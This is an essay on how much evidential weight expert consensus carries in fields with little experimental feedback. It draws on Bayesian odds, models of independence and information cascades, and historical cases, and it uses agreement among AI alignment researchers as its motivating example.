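# How much weight expert consensus deserves in fields with little experimental feedback

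## What it means to give weight to a consensus

Expert consensus is the agreement of a large majority of the relevant experts on a stated claim. Courts, governments and ordinary readers often rely on it, mostly because they lack the time or training to check the claim themselves. This is easy to defend in fields where experiments give quick results, since a claim that chemists agree on has usually survived many attempts to refute it. In other fields, experts agree just as firmly although no experiment has settled the matter or will soon. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have tried to work out how strong such agreement is as evidence.

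The problem is practical. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement, given in full in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a prohibition on development until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans also wanted to wait for scientific agreement.

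If a government adopted this rule and, some years later, most researchers said they knew how to proceed safely, an official would have to decide whether to lift the ban. The researchers would be agreeing about alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody could have tried their method on a superintelligent system, because none would exist yet, so the official would have little to go on besides their agreement.

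Dellsén doubts that there is one correct cut-off for how large a majority makes a consensus, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, a survey of the philosophical literature. A split of 51 to 49 is only a bare majority, but requiring 100 percent would rule out the reported 97 percent agreement that humans are warming the climate. Dellsén uses the word "unanimity" for agreement without dissent, so a consensus can have dissenters, meaning qualified people who reject it for stated reasons.

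Feedback means results that show experts whether their judgements were right. A weather forecaster, for example, gets it the next morning. A field is feedback-poor when such results are rare, late, ambiguous or absent.

Measuring an expert's calibration also requires feedback. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of work on expert forecasts, gives the usual definition: events to which a calibrated expert assigns a given probability happen, in the long run, with that frequency. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred days a 70 percent chance of rain, it should rain on about seventy of them. In a field with little feedback, an expert who claims to be 90 percent sure may be right nine times in ten or five times in ten, and neither the expert nor anyone else can tell which.

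Deference means adopting the experts' view because they hold it, without judging the arguments oneself. Giving weight to a consensus is broader, since weight comes in degrees.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move someone's confidence in a claim. It is easiest to use with odds: the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80 percent becomes 4 to 1. In the form that *Bayes' rule*, a University of Dundee text, sets out, it reads:

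posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the evidence is a consensus, this becomes:

likelihood ratio = (probability that the experts agree, if the claim is true) ÷ (probability that they agree, if it is false)

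Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a claim, and experts in the field would come to agree on a claim of this kind 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the reader's odds should rise to 4 to 1, or 80 percent confidence. In a second field, suppose experts would agree on such a claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and 75 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is now 1.2, and the same reader ends at odds of 1.2 to 1, or about 55 percent confidence. Experts in the second field agree more often, but their agreement is weak evidence because they would usually agree even if the claim were false.

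The prior matters too. Someone who gave the claim only a 10 percent chance to begin with, odds of 1 to 9, and who then meets a consensus with a ratio of 4, ends at 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. (The prior has to leave the experts' opinion out. Otherwise the same agreement counts twice.)

The number of experts matters only insofar as it changes the two probabilities in the formula. A petition with two thousand names has a ratio near 1 if most of the signers would have signed whether or not the claim was true. People who appeal to a consensus tend to reason that the experts would surely agree if the claim were true, which concerns only the numerator. The denominator, the probability that they would agree if the claim were false, is harder to estimate because it depends on how the agreement came about.

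### How a false claim wins agreement

One reason experts agree is shared training. Students who learn from the same teachers and textbooks adopt the same assumptions, so their later agreement partly repeats a judgement that someone else made once. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that in the extreme case, where the experts are perfect copies of one another, any number of them is no more accurate than one.

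The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a shortage of experiments slows the weeding out of false theories but does not prevent it, and he took the continued use of one economic theory as a sign of its validity. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) examines this argument with a model of academic careers in which two schools of thought compete and one describes the world better. Senior scientists train students in their own school, and a senior scientist picked at random then decides whether each student gets a permanent post. Students of the better school do better work on average, so they are more likely to get a post. Akerlof and Michaillat then add a bias that makes evaluators somewhat kinder to candidates from their own school and harsher to the others.

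Suppose, for illustration, that a field's tests barely distinguish the better school from the worse one, so unbiased evaluators turn down 40 percent of the better school's candidates and 50 percent of the worse school's. Now suppose evaluators favor their own school. Those from the better school turn down a fifth fewer of its candidates and pass a fifth fewer of the worse school's, while those from the worse school turn down a fifth more of the better school's candidates and pass a fifth more of their own. If the better school holds 10 percent of the senior posts, about 54 percent of its candidates succeed, against 58 percent of the worse school's, and it shrinks until it disappears. In Akerlof and Michaillat's equations, it needs to start with more than 22 percent of the posts to survive. Without the bias, it would win from any starting share. It would also do so with the bias if the tests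 were good enough for unbiased evaluators to turn down 57 percent of the worse school's candidates.

The model is crude, since it assumes that no senior scientist ever changes sides, and it doesn't estimate how often false schools win in practice. But it is enough to show that we can't infer that a claim is true from its lasting acceptance. Akerlof and Michaillat add historical cases, among them radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer that William Halsted introduced in the United States in 1892. In 1961 Crile published matched statistics indicating that milder surgery had the same mortality. In 1968 surgeons still chose the radical operation for 86 percent of the breast cancers they operated on, and it took a randomised trial, published in 1981, to confirm Crile's result. The profession had some feedback but was not in the habit of using it, and trainees had entered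 the profession by showing that they could perform the operation.

Fashion produces agreement faster than training does. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 essay, describes how people choose whom to defer to by looking at whom others already defer to, so early popularity compounds and hype can spread. The essay proposes this mechanism but gives no data. Competition for jobs and journal space can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. According to *The natural selection of bad science*, researchers whose methods readily produce positive results, true or false, have an advantage in that competition, and their ways of working crowd out others.

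Money can also affect which results get published. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) note in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* that sponsors of clinical trials often have some control over whether the results appear. They also cite a review of antidepressant studies registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive. They published only 3 of the 24 negative studies as negative and recast another 5 as positive.

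The model that Nissen and colleagues built can be used to calculate how such filtering changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose an experiment comes out positive 60 percent of the time if a claim is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. A positive result then has a ratio of 3. Suppose also that journals publish every positive result and a tenth of the negative ones. Positive results will then make up 94 percent of the published record if the claim is true and 71 percent if it is false, so the ratio for a published positive result is about 1.3. Readers unaware of the filter still treat it as 3, and on average each new paper makes them more confident, even when the claim is false. Nissen and colleagues found that with these error and publication rates, a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact, even though the community initially gave it a 10 percent chance of being true.

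All of this raises the bottom of the fraction while the top stays high, which pulls the ratio towards 1. If money or fashion favoured the false claim in particular, the ratio could even go below 1, and agreement would be evidence against the claim.

### What to believe, what to do and what to study

Two people who disagree about a consensus are often answering different questions, one about what to believe and the other about what to do. The calculation above concerns belief, which is not enough on its own to settle what anyone should do.

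In the official's case, suppose that lifting the ban brings a gain of 1 if the researchers are right and a loss of 9 if they are wrong. Lifting it then has a positive expected value only if the probability that they are right exceeds 90 percent. An official who is 80 percent confident should keep the ban, despite thinking that the researchers are probably right. A small precaution against a large harm can be justified at a much lower probability. If the precaution brings a loss of 1 when the warning is false and a net gain of 9 when it is true, the official should take it whenever the warning has more than a 10 percent chance of being true, even if it is probably mistaken. Deciding whether to act on expert advice therefore requires weighing the possible gains and losses as well as the probability that the experts are right.

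Experts may also agree less in their beliefs than they appear to. Dellsén distinguishes believing a theory from accepting it, which is a policy of treating it as true in some context, such as making predictions. Scientists can accept a theory in this sense while thinking it speculative, so an outsider who infers their beliefs from how they work will overestimate how much they agree.

A scientist who finds that nearly every colleague disagrees has a reason to be less confident, just as a layperson would. But a scientist who defers also removes one independent judgement from the pool that laypeople rely on. Dellsén argues that communities whose members do not automatically defer to the majority reach more reliable agreements. A physicist can therefore reasonably spend ten years on the alternative while still being willing to bet on the consensus. For whoever pays for the research, the value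 of a test depends on whether its result could change a decision. The official who needs to be 90 percent confident should pay a good deal for a test when she is at 80 percent, but much less when she is already at 99.

### Two starting positions

Those who favour deference argue that laypeople have no better guide than expert opinion. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer (2005) compares choosing between the experts' judgement and one's own to choosing between two measuring instruments, one right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Anyone who can use only one will choose the more accurate. Huemer defines experts as intelligent, well-informed people who have spent a long time on the question, and ordinary readers have no advantage that offsets this. If readers study the arguments and agree with the experts, their conclusion is no more accurate than if they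 had simply deferred, and if they disagree, they are probably the ones who are wrong. Huemer thinks combining the two judgements would help little, because readers should give their own impression a small weight but are tempted to give it a large one. Where the experts are divided, he recommends suspending judgement.

Solomon takes a milder view in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*. Experts are more likely than non-experts to be right, and their agreement can add to the evidence, though Solomon does not treat consensus as certainty. Bertrand Russell took much the same view in *Sceptical Essays* (1928). In a passage quoted in Patheos' *Skepticism and Consensus*, he wrote that non-experts must accept a unanimous expert opinion as more likely to be right than its opposite. He also thought that when experts disagree, non-experts cannot regard any opinion as certain.

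The sceptics reply that agreement without tests may show only conformity. The novelist Michael Crichton (2003) gave the popular form of this argument in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at Caltech. He held that consensus is no part of science, which needs just one investigator who is right and has results that others can verify. That fairly describes how a test overturns a majority, but it gives no guidance on questions where no one can yet produce such results.

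A better sceptical argument starts from Huemer's own analogy. Someone who knows that an instrument is right 80 percent of the time has tested it on cases with known answers. In a feedback-poor field, nobody has been able to test the experts this way, or not often enough, so they may be right 80 percent of the time or only 55. Huemer accepts that bias can make experts less reliable than ordinary people, but he wants evidence that it has done so in the case at hand, not just the possibility.

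Huemer is right to rank the experts above the layperson, but his argument does not establish how reliable they are, so it does not refute the sceptic. A reader can accept that the experts are the best source available and still conclude that their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. In that case the sensible course is to stay close to the prior, and certainly not to trust one's own hunch instead. The size of the ratio is still in dispute, and it depends on facts about the particular field.

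A reader can look into those facts in order: what exactly the experts agree on, how independently they reached that agreement, how much feedback their field gets, how often similar agreements have held up, and how good the dissenters' reasons are. The examples come from continental drift, macroeconomics, nutrition science, theoretical physics and mathematics. The same steps then apply to what researchers believe about AI alignment.

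## Checking what the experts agree on and how independently they judge

In 1994 a United Nations conference in Cairo produced a consensus document on population and development. According to one study of the conference, the parties left key terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different readings, which let them act as if they agreed. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller concludes that if this is so, the document cannot express shared knowledge. A reader who hears of a consensus should therefore write the claim down precisely, then check that the experts agree on that claim and not on a vaguer or weaker one.

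Even the familiar 97 percent figure for climate change needs checking. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* reports that 97.1 percent of the abstracts in climate journals that took a position endorsed the theory that human activity is partly responsible for recent warming. The figure counts abstracts rather than scientists, leaves out abstracts that took no position, and doesn't show whether climate scientists agree on how fast the warming will go. Automatic methods of measuring agreement have similar problems. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* describes an algorithm that infers agreement from clusters of citations, on the assumption that people mostly cite work they agree with. Critics found different clusters once they separated approving from disapproving citations.

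The choice of experts can change the answer. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, cites a survey of philosophers in which 70 percent of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16 percent of all respondents. What "the experts" are reported to think about God therefore depends largely on which of these groups is chosen.

Experts can also work with a claim without believing it. Eighteenth-century scientists who used the caloric theory all reasoned about heat as an invisible fluid, but some thought the fluid was real and others only found it useful. Miller treats scientific consensus in general as this kind of acceptance, in which members let a claim stand as the group's position whatever each believes privately. Sometimes they do so for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 1956, leading geneticists wrote a consensus report on atomic radiation for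 the US National Academy of Sciences. They disagreed widely about safe doses but hid this, partly because they feared physicists would otherwise take over the subject and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

An anonymous poll avoids this problem, though pollsters seldom check that everyone understood the question the same way. It is best to have both a poll and a joint statement, and to be suspicious if they differ.

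### Miller's three conditions

Experts may agree because they know the answer, but they may also have reached it by luck, share a bias that keeps misleading them, or have presented a united front for some practical purpose, as the geneticists did. Miller argues that an outsider may infer a claim from a consensus when knowledge explains the consensus better than these alternatives do. Miller considers this likely when the experts share standards, varied evidence seems to support the claim, and the experts are socially diverse. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

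Miller calls the sharing of standards "social calibration", which is unrelated to the calibration of forecasts. It requires experts to share a formalism, a basic picture of what exists and rules of evidence. The sociologist Steve Fuller wanted them to share an interpretation too. Miller's counterexample is quantum mechanics, where physicists use the same mathematics but disagree about what it means. They still have a consensus, but it covers only what all the interpretations accept. This seems right, and it makes the condition useful for narrowing a claim to what experts agree on. The condition does little to show that the narrower claim is true, since astrologers could also meet it.

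The demand for varied evidence came out of a dispute about independence. Alvin Goldman had argued that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert reached the view partly independently, because the agreement of a guru's hundred followers counts for no more than the guru's own opinion. Aviezer Tucker applied the test to groups. He argued that the agreement of a large, uncoerced community probably comes from knowledge if no common interest or ideology could explain it. Miriam Solomon objected that unrelated biases can happen to favor the same conclusion. Tucker answered that many separate biases would hardly ever produce complete agreement. Miller points out that complete agreement is rare in any case. If each of 100 people has a 95 percent chance of accepting a claim, all of them will accept it only 0.6 percent of the time, but at least 90 will do so 99 percent of the time.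 We usually call agreement with a few dissenters a consensus, and a combination of biases can easily produce that.

Miller therefore asks directly whether different methods point to the same conclusion and whether the group has ignored or suppressed contrary evidence. This is a better question than Tucker's, but it is hard for a layperson to answer. It is also the test that fields with little feedback are most likely to fail. Where experiments are scarce, the "lines of evidence" may be several arguments that share a premise, and an error in that premise would undermine them all.

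Social diversity is the most disputed of the three. Miller imagines that epidemiologists and chemists, using different methods, all find passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies turn out to have paid for every study. The evidence would still look varied, but nobody would go on trusting the consensus. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga replies that strict rules for collecting and weighing evidence can be enough, and that diversity is helpful but optional. Miller notes that every known method of weighing evidence leaves room for judgement, which depends partly on people's backgrounds. Others object that science excluded most of humanity for centuries and still found good theories. Miller answers that diversity comes in degrees, and gives examples of theories that went unquestioned for lack of it.

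The tobacco example shows that experts should differ in whatever might bias them on the question at hand, such as who pays them. Miller draws a broader rule from it, that experts should also be diverse in general, to guard against biases nobody has thought of. The evidence for this broader rule consists of historical examples rather than measurements.

A consensus that fails these conditions may still be correct, but Miller argues that the agreement then adds nothing to the experts' own reasons. In Bayesian terms, the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

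### Disagreement as a good sign

The geneticists of 1956 assumed that the public would trust them less if they disagreed openly. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement on related questions should increase trust. Experts who follow a leader or each other have no obvious reason to do so on only one topic. If they agree on one theory but disagree on related questions, it is more likely that they look at the evidence and that the evidence on this theory was clear.

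Dellsén proves that the argument works under exactly one condition. Given that the experts agree on the theory, they must be more likely to disagree on the other questions if the theory is justified than if it is not. Put numbers on it: a field that has agreed on a justified theory quarrels about related matters 80 percent of the time, and one that has agreed on an unjustified theory does so 50 percent of the time, because it agrees too easily. The quarrels then have a likelihood ratio of 1.6. A reader at 2 to 1 moves to 3.2 to 1, or from 67 to 76 percent confidence that the experts' evidence justifies the theory. (Dellsén's conclusion concerns justification, which is a little weaker than truth.)

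Dellsén argues that experts who disagree may have different evidence, so their disagreement doesn't show that they are reasoning badly, as some people conclude. At most, Dellsén says, it shows that some of them are irrational, and the rational ones accepted the consensus too.

Disagreement among experts strengthens the case for what they do agree on only if someone who rejected the agreed claim could have stayed in the field and had a career. Members of a field may argue about everything except the premise that brought them into it. Theologians of one church, for example, dispute a great deal, but their disputes are no evidence for the creed they all had to accept.

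*Consensus versus Unanimity* concerns dissent on the agreed claim itself. Dellsén imagines 100 experts, at least 51 of whom are known to accept a theory. The other 49 either judged it for themselves or engaged in groupthink, meaning virtually all of them adopted the majority view regardless of the evidence. The probability of groupthink is only 1 percent. Experts who judge for themselves accept a true theory 90 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time.

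If the theory is true and nobody copies, there is about an 18 percent chance that exactly 44 of the 49 accept it, which makes 95 out of 100, and a 0.6 percent chance that all 49 do, because people who work independently make mistakes. Complete agreement is therefore much more surprising among independent experts than among copiers. Suppose that groupthink leads to complete agreement one time in ten and to a split of 95 to 5 one time in twenty. The split then has a likelihood ratio of about 370, compared with about 7 for complete agreement. Dellsén's own figures differ in detail, but support for the theory again peaks at 95, and complete agreement supports it about as much as agreement by 86 out of 100.

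This doesn't apply everywhere. Dellsén excludes claims on which experts could hardly be wrong by now, such as that bacteria cause tuberculosis. The numbers also depend on the assumption that experts who don't copy are fully independent, which inflates the ratio for the split. The dissenters also have to come from the same process as everyone else. If a company hires five scientists to object, their objections are no evidence that the other 95 thought for themselves.

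### Wright's criticism

Both arguments rest on the idea that experts who decide for themselves provide better evidence than experts who don't. Dellsén (2020) offered a proof of this, but Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that the proof depends on an assumption that presupposes the conclusion.

Dellsén compared two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept a hypothesis, but the members of one group depend more on each other. The more dependent group agrees more often. To keep expertise equal, Dellsén also assumed that both groups agree equally often when the hypothesis is true. All of the dependent group's extra agreement must then be on false hypotheses, so its agreement must be worse evidence.

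Whether an autonomous group's agreement is stronger evidence than a dependent group's can depend on whether the two groups agree equally often on true hypotheses or on false ones. Suppose a hypothesis has even odds of being true, and the autonomous group agrees on it 70 percent of the time if it is true and 10 percent if it is false, or 40 percent overall. Its agreement then makes the hypothesis 87.5 percent likely. The dependent group agrees 50 percent of the time overall. If it also agrees on true hypotheses 70 percent of the time, it must agree on false ones 30 percent of the time, and its agreement makes the hypothesis 70 percent likely. If it instead agrees on false hypotheses 10 percent of the time, as the autonomous group does, it must agree on true ones 90 percent of the time, and its agreement makes the hypothesis 90 percent likely.

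According to Wright, Dellsén replied in correspondence that the comparison concerns only cases where both groups have already agreed, so it doesn't matter that dependence might have helped one of them agree correctly. This doesn't fix the proof, because the 87.5, 70 and 90 percent above are all probabilities given that the group has agreed, and the reversal still occurs.

Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, for a reason that no formal proof can supply. When one expert accepts a hypothesis on another's word, the group loses any objections the first could have raised. A group that examines a hypothesis from more critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a false one. Autonomy is therefore worth little among people who think alike. Ten identical experts who decide separately have in effect checked the same evidence ten times. A macroeconomist from the US Federal Reserve, an experimental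 economist and a sociologist would together check a claim about unemployment better than three Federal Reserve macroeconomists.

The argument about unanimity still holds despite this criticism, because it openly assumes that groupthinkers' votes carry no information. But Wright's point raises the practical problem of working out how much a given degree of dependence weakens the evidence from a consensus.

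### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of experts

The classic result about counting judgements is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent given the truth, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong.

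Under these assumptions, we can calculate the likelihood ratio of each vote. Suppose 70 of 100 experts accept a claim and 30 reject it, and each is right 60 percent of the time. Each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. The 30 votes against cancel 30 of the votes in favour, and the remaining 40 multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power 40, or about 11 million. Someone who gave the claim one chance in a thousand would then have to be virtually certain of it, even though 30 percent of the experts reject it and each expert is only slightly more reliable than chance.

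That number isn't credible, because it assumes that the experts judge independently. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, describes the same problem with experiments. If repeated runs counted as independent given the truth, a scientist could drive the support for a hypothesis as high as it can go by repeating an experiment with trivial changes. Scientists don't accept this, because the runs share elements that could produce the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true. The same applies to experts who share evidence. Suppose that on three questions out of four their shared evidence is sound and each expert is right 70 percent of the time, while on the fourth it is misleading and each is right 30 percent of the time. Each expert is still right 60 percent of the time on average, but even a very large group will have a correct majority on only three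 questions in four, so a landslide vote has a ratio of only about 3.

A rough correction uses the effective number of experts, meaning the number of fully independent experts whose agreement would carry as much evidence as the actual group's:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the actual number of experts and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 when they err independently to 1 when they always err together. The formula follows from the variance of an average. If n estimates each have variance v and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same as the average of a smaller number of independent estimates.

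For 100 experts and r = 0.2 the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. If these split 70 to 30 like the real ones, the margin in favour is 1.9 votes, and 1.5 to the power 1.9 is about 2.2. Eleven million has shrunk to roughly 2. Other values of r give the following, for the same 70 to 30 vote and a reader who starts at even odds:

| Correlation r | Effective number of experts | Likelihood ratio | Reader's confidence |
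|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11 million | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 3,500 | 99.97% |
| 0.05 | 17 | 15 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 58% |

A correlation of r = 0.2 between experts is modest. Two independent experts who are each right 60 percent of the time are both wrong on 16 percent of questions, but at r = 0.2 they are both wrong on 21 percent. An observer who knew the pair well might never notice the difference. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 at r = 0.2.

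The device is crude because it accounts for the size of the correlation but not for how it arises. If the experts' reliability rises and falls together from question to question, a fuller calculation gives a ratio of 1.9, close to the rough one. The correlation is also 0.2 if all 100 experts instead copy a single colleague on one question in five and judge independently on the rest. In that case, a 70 to 30 vote can occur only if nobody copied, so the ratio returns to 11 million. A unanimous vote is almost certainly copied, and its ratio is 1.5. This is an extreme form of Dellsén's argument about unanimity.

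A worse problem is that r is seldom measured. Estimating it requires the same experts' answers to many questions whose correct answers later became known, and a field with little feedback has few such questions. The reader therefore has to guess r from how the agreement came about, and the table mainly shows how much depends on that guess.

### Where the correlation comes from

An information cascade begins when people can see earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. In a simple model, experts announce their views one after another, and each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 60 percent of the time. If the first two say yes, a third whose own evidence points to no should still say yes, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel and the process starts again with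 the next pair. Eventually a pair agrees and everybody after them follows. Even with a hundred experts who all reason correctly, the cascade settles on the wrong answer 31 percent of the time, and their near-unanimity has a likelihood ratio of just 2.25.

Real cascades probably involve prestige as well. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered N-rays, a supposed form of radiation similar to X-rays. Several other French physicists then said they had observed them too, although N-rays do not exist. Dellsén attributes the episode to Blondlot's authority.

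Experts who share training or data tend to make the same errors, even if they never see each other's judgments. If everyone analyses one dataset, an error in it affects every conclusion, however carefully each analyst works. Division of labour makes sharing data hard to avoid. Miller cites John Beatty's observation that a consensus may show only that researchers trust each other's results, not that the theory has survived rigorous tests.

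Some dependence helps, though. If one expert explains an argument to another, who checks it and is convinced, their votes become correlated, but both experts may also become more accurate. If discussion raised each expert's accuracy from 60 to 75 percent while r stayed at 0.2, the 70 to 30 vote would have a ratio of about 8 instead of 2. The reader therefore needs to know whether the experts gave each other reasons or only conclusions.

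Selection can bias a field before its members have met. People rarely spend a career on string theory, the attempt to describe all particles as tiny vibrating strings, if they think it hopeless. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that this would happen even to perfectly rational people with the same values. They come across different evidence early on, and those whose evidence happens to favour the field's premise see more value in studying it, so they become the specialists. The same selection affects surveys of AI researchers about the dangers of AI, because people who take those dangers seriously are more likely to study them.

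If studying philosophy of religion changed nobody's mind, theists would have to be about twelve times as likely as other philosophers to choose the specialty for their share to rise from 16 percent to 70 percent. That is conceivable for a subject such as God, but the survey results would also fit if specialists know arguments their colleagues have missed. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what the specialists believed before they started and how many changed their minds in each direction.

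A reader of the essay objected that string theory's mathematics is worth studying whether or not it describes our world, so people can enter the field without believing the theory is true. The objection is partly fair, and it suggests a useful check. The most informative people to ask are those who can follow the arguments but whose careers don't depend on the answer, such as physicists in neighbouring specialties or people who trained in the field and left.

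### Zollman's model and the ulcer case

The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model in 2010 in which more communication can make scientists less likely to correct a shared error. Each scientist chooses between two methods with unknown success rates. In every round, each runs a thousand trials of the method that currently looks better to them. They then use Bayes' rule to update their estimates from their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to in a network.

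The trouble arises because a method produces new data only when someone uses it. Suppose the better method has an unlucky run early on. If everyone sees everyone's results, they may all switch to the worse method at once, leaving no new data to correct the mistake. In a sparser network, some scientists don't hear about the bad run, keep using the better method and eventually gather enough good results to win the others over. Stubborn initial opinions protect the community in a similar way. But with both sparse links and stubborn opinions, the disagreement never ends. Zollman concluded that diversity is useful for a time but should not last.

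His main historical example was the peptic ulcer. In the first half of the twentieth century, some doctors blamed excess stomach acid and others blamed bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had found no bacteria in stomach lining biopsies from 1,180 people, but his technique could not detect the spiral bacteria that live there. According to the usual account, the profession dropped the bacterial theory because of this study and treated acid for thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers. Marshall infected himself with it in 1984 to support their case and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

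Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested whether researchers were still pursuing the bacterial theory before Palmer. They searched 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of these just listed it among other factors. The string "acid" appeared in 145. The sample leaves out other languages and unpublished work, but the gap is so wide that Palmer is very unlikely to have ended active research on the theory.

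Radomski and colleagues find several older reasons for the decline of the bacterial theory of ulcers. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. An operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion seemed to work. Many doctors blamed stress, especially after ulcers spread among soldiers in the Second World War. To explain why the error lasted, Miller adds that drug companies had little interest in a cure that a patient would need only once when they could sell antacids for life. These pressures were independent of one another but all favoured the same mistake, as Solomon, arguing against Tucker, had warned could happen.

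The model thus loses its best example, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement is easy to find. The model also leaves out the fact that wide circulation exposes a bad study to more critics as well as more believers. Its result depends on the set-up too. If the better method is much better, or each batch of trials is larger, an unlucky run will very rarely last long enough to fool everyone, and the advantage of a sparse network fades. Miller summarises variants by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner that include scientists whose bias no evidence can shift. These communities can settle on a falsehood or never agree. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that whatever keeps alternatives under consideration can also delay agreement on a theory that is right.

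So the model doesn't justify a funder keeping scientists apart. Its central mechanism is still possible, though, and a reader can look for it without knowing how a field's members communicate. The acid theory would have looked well supported in a 1953 literature search, but hardly anyone in the sample was testing the main alternative. When a field has stopped testing alternatives to its agreed view, each further year of agreement adds very little evidence.

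## Judging how much feedback a field gets

Another year of agreement is stronger evidence for a claim the more likely researchers were to expose the claim that year if it was false. Suppose a field tests each accepted claim once a year, and each test independently has a 20 percent chance of exposing a false claim and never rejects a true one. After ten years, about 11 percent of the false claims remain accepted. If the field runs only one such test a decade, 80 percent do. A true claim is therefore about 9 times as likely as a false one to survive ten years with yearly tests, but only 1.25 times as likely with one test a decade.

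Experts also need feedback to become good judges. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that what the expert can observe reliably indicates what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

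Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose many good bets, but they can still learn because good play makes money over enough hands.

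Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas scientists defend their claims with explicit arguments. But scientists also rely on trained judgement to decide which assumptions are plausible and which anomalies they can ignore. Someone who never learns how such judgements turned out has little chance to get better at making them.

An expert's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very confident.

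### Which experts do well

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why decision researchers found experts full of biases while cognitive scientists found them better than novices at nearly everything. Shanteau argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of experts. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while the cognitive scientists had mostly studied people whose subject matter stays the same, such as physicists.

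In the evidence Shanteau reviewed, astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, chess masters, mathematicians and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly. The successful groups tended to have more predictable problems and better feedback. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and bad at others.

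Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), an essay on education, gives Hogarth's example of a kind environment, a meteorologist's work. His example of a wicked one is that of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

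Hogarth later redefined the terms in a paper with Lejarraga and Soyer. According to its abstract, which Brooker (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, an environment is kind if the setting where people learn matches the setting where they apply what they learned. This definition is more useful for judging a consensus, because experts can get excellent feedback in one setting and then make claims about another.

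### Weather forecasters and political experts

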